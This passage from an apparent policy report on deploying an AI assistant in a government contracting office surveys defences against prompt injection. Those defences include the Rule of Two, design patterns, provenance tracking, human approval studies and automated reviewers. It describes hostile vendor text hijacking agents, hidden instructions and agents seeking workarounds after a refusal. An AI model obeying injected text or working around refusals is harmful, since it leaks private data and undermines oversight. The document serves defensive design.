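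The system decides what access to grant before the assistant opens any documents, so it can't account for what an attached tasking will require. It can also grant too much access if the specialist pastes a vendor's hostile text into the request.

Developers can also train the agent to use less of the access it has. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that such training raised the share of test runs a small model completed safely from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. The paper presents the training as an addition to enforced limits. Training may make accidents rarer, but an attacker can still try to override it with a prompt injection.

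### Separate tools and the Rule of Two

Another option is to split the assistant in two. One tool reads vendors' mail but can't open the bids, and the other searches the bids but never reads incoming mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a general rule. Until models can reliably resist injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

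- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with outsiders.

The contracting office could use each pair for different work:

| What the assistant has | Work it can do | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text and private data | Read mail and files, and draft replies for a person to send | A false answer, or a harmful draft that the specialist sends |
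| Private data and outside action | Send notices and update records, using only text that staff wrote | Vendors' text that has slipped into staff records |
| Untrusted text and outside action | Acknowledge every vendor's email without access to agency files | A foolish or offensive reply in the office's name |

The last row restores the automatic acknowledgements that a read-only assistant can't send. The middle row is harder to achieve in a contracting office because bids are private and, since vendors wrote them, untrusted. An assistant that reads a bid therefore already has two of the properties and shouldn't send anything by itself.

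Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session if the change goes only one way. The assistant could search the web for market prices, lose its outside connections, and then open the bids to compare them. Staff would get back web search, which commercial chatbots also offer, so this might reduce unapproved use more than restoring email would. A malicious web page could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't make the assistant leak the bids.

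Meta supports the rule with worked examples but reports no tests of it. Its advice on email may also be too relaxed, since it would let an agent that reads untrusted mail write to trusted recipients without review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could email someone inside the organisation and ask them to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert.

### Six patterns for narrower tools

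Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they propose six patterns for tools with narrower jobs. In the contracting office, the patterns might look like this:

| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What it can't do or prevent |
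|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed menu, such as "send the standard late notice", and never reads the results | Handle a request that isn't on the menu |
| Plan, then execute | Lists its steps before opening vendors' files | Stop a file from changing what a notice says |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model to read each shipping report and return only "late" or "on time" | Stop a report from lying about its own delivery |
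| Dual LLM | Plans with one model, while a second model without tools reads vendors' text and fills in blanks that the first can't see | Guarantee that the blanks are filled in correctly |
| Code, then execute | Writes a program for the whole task before reading any data, as CaMeL does | Add a step that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimization | Turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request before writing the answer | Stop instructions hidden in the database |

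Map-reduce suits the weekly check of every open delivery, which nobody would do by hand. Malicious instructions in a report can make that delivery look on time, which the vendor could also do by lying about the date, but they can't affect the other deliveries or send anything.

The paper works through ten applications but doesn't measure how many tasks each design completes. The tests of CaMeL show that a design can complete far fewer tasks when the work doesn't fit its pattern. Someone also has to build a tool for each job. That may be worthwhile for late notices, which an office sends every week, but not for a request that comes up twice a year.

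### Permissions that depend on who wrote the text

Fixed plans fail on the supervisor's attached tasking because they treat all outside text alike, including instructions from someone entitled to give them. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes checking who wrote the text. Software outside the model keeps a list of everyone whose words have influenced the agent's next action. The action goes ahead only if the organisation's existing access rules would let everyone on the list take it.

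Suppose the tasking requires correcting a date in a contract record. The specialist and the supervisor may both edit that record, so the assistant can make the change even though nobody planned it. If the assistant then opens a vendor's email, the vendor joins the list of people whose permissions limit the assistant. Vendors may not edit contract records, so the assistant can't either for the rest of that session. It should therefore correct the record before it reads the email.

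A filter that checks only wording can't make this distinction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two filters on 8,400 emails, some of which claimed authority the user had never granted. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents an agent from taking an action that someone on the list isn't allowed to take, provided the system accurately records every influence. They also tested the rule in 351 simulated cases, without a language model. The agent could safely complete 208 of them. When the records showed exactly who had written each text, the rule allowed all 208 and blocked every unsafe action. When they showed only who might have written each text, the rule still blocked the unsafe actions but wrongly refused 35 of the 208 safe cases. An agency whose staff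 share folders without reliable authorship records would be closer to the second result.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how useful a real agent would remain, and their runs on AgentDojo involved only reading. The proof doesn't cover messages, so it wouldn't guarantee that the assistant keeps a rival's prices out of an email. The proof also fails if a supervisor pastes a vendor's paragraph into a tasking and the system records only the supervisor as its author. The rule still blocks work that vendors legitimately start, such as recording a new delivery date from a vendor's email.

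### Which actions a person should approve

Tasks that start with a vendor's email and end in an action usually need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them, then blocking the most dangerous, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending the rest to a person. The contracting office might forbid sending bids to vendors, allow searches and drafts, and require approval for notices and changes to delivery dates.

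*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs even fewer approvals because it tracks where data came from. It asks for approval only when it can't show that an action complies with the security policy, and it plans its work to avoid such cases. On AgentDojo, this agent finished 59.1 percent of tasks without an approval, compared with 24.3 percent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action, both using o3-mini.

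This result changes how an agency should read the losses in earlier tests. Kolluri and colleagues point out that those tests usually compared a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended agent that never had to ask. If an agency would require approval for every email anyway, tracking the data can make the tool more useful.

Their agent can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval can replace ten. This would suit the attached tasking, but it concentrates the risk in one decision. If an email hides instructions in white text on a white background, a specialist who vouches for the email also vouches for those instructions. The tests were run on the assumption that the user would always decide correctly.

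### How often people catch a bad request

People often don't. Three studies from 2026 planted improper requests among legitimate ones:

| Study | Improper requests each person saw | Share stopped with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
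| Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The studies used different tasks, but the rarity of bad requests probably explains part of the gap. Someone who sees an improper request every few minutes has a reason to stay alert. A contract specialist might approve notices for months before a hostile one appears, which is closer to Anthropic's test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

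Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. Even so, its records of real use suggest a similar habit. Users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, and people reject plans for many reasons besides security, but the difference still suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one more command.

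Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. An agency therefore shouldn't take a high approval rate as evidence that staff trust the tool or have checked its work.

A person may also fail to notice when the agent is misleading them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, including one biased by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. This matters even for a read-only assistant, because its main remaining danger is a false answer.

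### What better approval costs

More informative approval prompts help, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 people one of four approval screens. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked fine, so a plain prompt gave no sign of the problem.

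| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The study was too small to show that the summary itself reduced unsafe approvals, but the summary did save time compared with the full log.

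If forty notices need eighty approvals, the short prompt would take about 22 minutes and the summary about 44. That may be longer than the specialist would need to send the notices by hand. The office could instead show all forty notices on one screen for a single approval, as long as the specialist reads them.

The gain in security could be worth the extra time. In the previous section's example, an assistant that received 1,000 hostile emails a year would obey three of them. If the specialist stopped 13.6 percent of the resulting messages, about 2.6 leaks a year would remain, compared with about 0.7 if a better screen let the specialist stop 75.8 percent. These rates come from other kinds of work, so an official should use them only to see how much the number of leaks depends on the share of messages the specialist stops.

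Letting users set rules in advance reduced interruptions but weakened protection in Yan's study of 113 people outside the software industry. The participants who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably reduce the total time participants spent. These participants also blocked 20.1 percentage points less improper activity than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the improper requests that reached them. Some may have liked the extra help, since the improper actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

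"Always allow" buttons save more time, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that they silently expand what the agent can do unsupervised. An official who approved a tool on condition that staff review every message should therefore make sure staff can't turn off the reviews.

### Letting software do the routine checking

An automated reviewer can take over the routine approvals. Anthropic's version blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. After improvements, it still missed 7 percent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had written to defeat it, and Anthropic had used some of those attacks to make the improvements. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with the reviewer on. But only 0.09 percent had succeeded against Anthropic's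 models without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection the reviewer adds.

Automation also takes some control away from users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only two choices, constant approval requests or an automated reviewer that users can barely influence. An agency could combine the two by letting software decide the clear cases and sending the few that remain to a person. That person would still need good information. In Yan's study, an automated reviewer flagged all seven improper actions, but participants approved them 46 percent of the time.

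### Releasing functions in stages

An agency can switch on a function for one office before offering it to everyone. That office can again do the tasks it had lost, and a mistake affects fewer people. Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March and general availability in July. In August the company made auto mode the default on several plans but left it optional for large organisations, to give administrators time to review it.

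No agency appears to have published results from a staged release of this kind. A trial with no successful attacks would prove little by itself. If ten hostile emails arrived and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, so the agency would also need to plant test attacks. An ATO with conditions could set an end date for the trial, so that someone has to review the results.

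### Access by data type and faster requests

The agency could also vary the assistant's access with the sensitivity of the material. The assistant might search the web and send mail while it works on public solicitations, then lose both functions when it opens CUI. This would help staff whose work is mostly public, like the DHS analyst who lost access to Claude. The consultancy DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* advises organisations to state which classes of data may go into which AI tool, but it doesn't measure the effect of doing so. The main danger is that the assistant would keep both functions while reading a sensitive document that nobody has marked.

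Permissions can also depend on where the data is going. Anthropic's reviewer checks whether a code repository is public or private before it lets the agent upload anything, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. Similarly, a contracting assistant could be allowed to send a vendor's contract to that vendor but not to anyone else.

Staff will find gaps in whatever the agency permits at first. Restricted environments are hard to keep up to date because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes. An agency could put a request button in the tool and promise a decision within, say, five working days. When the assistant can't search the web, the specialist could explain why the task needs a web search, and the security office could grant access for that task or for everyone.

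Requests for more access should come from the specialist, since a hostile document could prompt the assistant to make one. The assistant should also stop when it lacks a permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, which can take them beyond what the user wanted. No published study appears to have tested whether a faster request process reduces the use of unapproved AI tools.

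### Blocking public chatbots and offering an alternative

The best before-and-after figures come from Netskope, which sells software that monitors companies' cloud traffic. Among AI users at the organisations it monitors, the share using personal AI apps fell from 78 to 47 percent in a year, while use of employer-managed accounts grew. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) gives the period as October 2024 to October 2025. One would expect this shift if approved tools draw people away from personal accounts.

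The approved tools may not have caused the fall in personal use. Nine in ten organisations also blocked at least one AI app, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*, and some staff may have moved to phones that the software can't monitor. The number of people could also rise while the percentage falls. If an organisation went from 100 AI users to 200 while personal use fell from 78% to 47%, the number of people using personal tools would grow from 78 to 94.

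Over the same year, the average number of data policy violations involving AI more than doubled, to 223 a month per organisation. More people using AI, or better detection, could explain the increase. But an agency that tracked only the share of staff using personal accounts might think its problem was shrinking while more sensitive data was leaving.

Offering an approved tool doesn't end unapproved use. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports research in which 79 percent of organisations officially provided AI services, yet 53 percent of knowledge workers admitted using unapproved ones. Some employers have banned a tool and then offered a replacement. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and launched its own interface in August 2024, according to IBM's *Four ways your organization can lower the security risk from shadow AI*. But no figures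 have been published for unapproved use before and after the change, either at JPMorgan or at DHS, which switched to DHSChat.

### What to measure before changing access

An agency can learn a good deal from its own tool before it loosens or tightens anything:

| Measurement | What it can tell the official | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks abandoned or refused | Which missing functions block the most work | Tasks that staff never try |
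| Permissions requested and used | Which access staff need and which they could lose | Needs that staff don't report |
| Traffic to public chatbots | Whether use rises or falls after a change | Personal phones, and what people typed |
| Injection test results | How often attacks succeed with a given set of functions | New kinds of attack |

The count of abandoned tasks is more useful if the agency follows up on a sample. It could pick fifty tasks each month and ask each user whether they finished the work by hand, took it to a chatbot or dropped it.

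For permissions, the agency can borrow two measures from Kolluri and colleagues: the number of approvals people give on completed tasks, and the share of tasks that need none. It should also test the people who approve requests, so that the official knows how much protection human approval gives in that office. Following Anthropic's method, it could occasionally replace the text of a harmless request with that of a harmful one and record whether the reviewer stops it, without running the harmful action.

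The agency should record visits to public chatbot sites for several weeks before adding the new function and leave a similar office without it for comparison, because a new model or a news story can also increase visits.

The injection tests should use the agency's own functions and attacks the vendor hasn't seen, and the agency should repeat them whenever the model changes. It should also count scenarios separately from attempts. The outside evaluation of Anthropic's reviewer made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, that would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4 percent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike, and with only 72 scenarios tested, attacks could still work in up to about 4 percent of scenarios.
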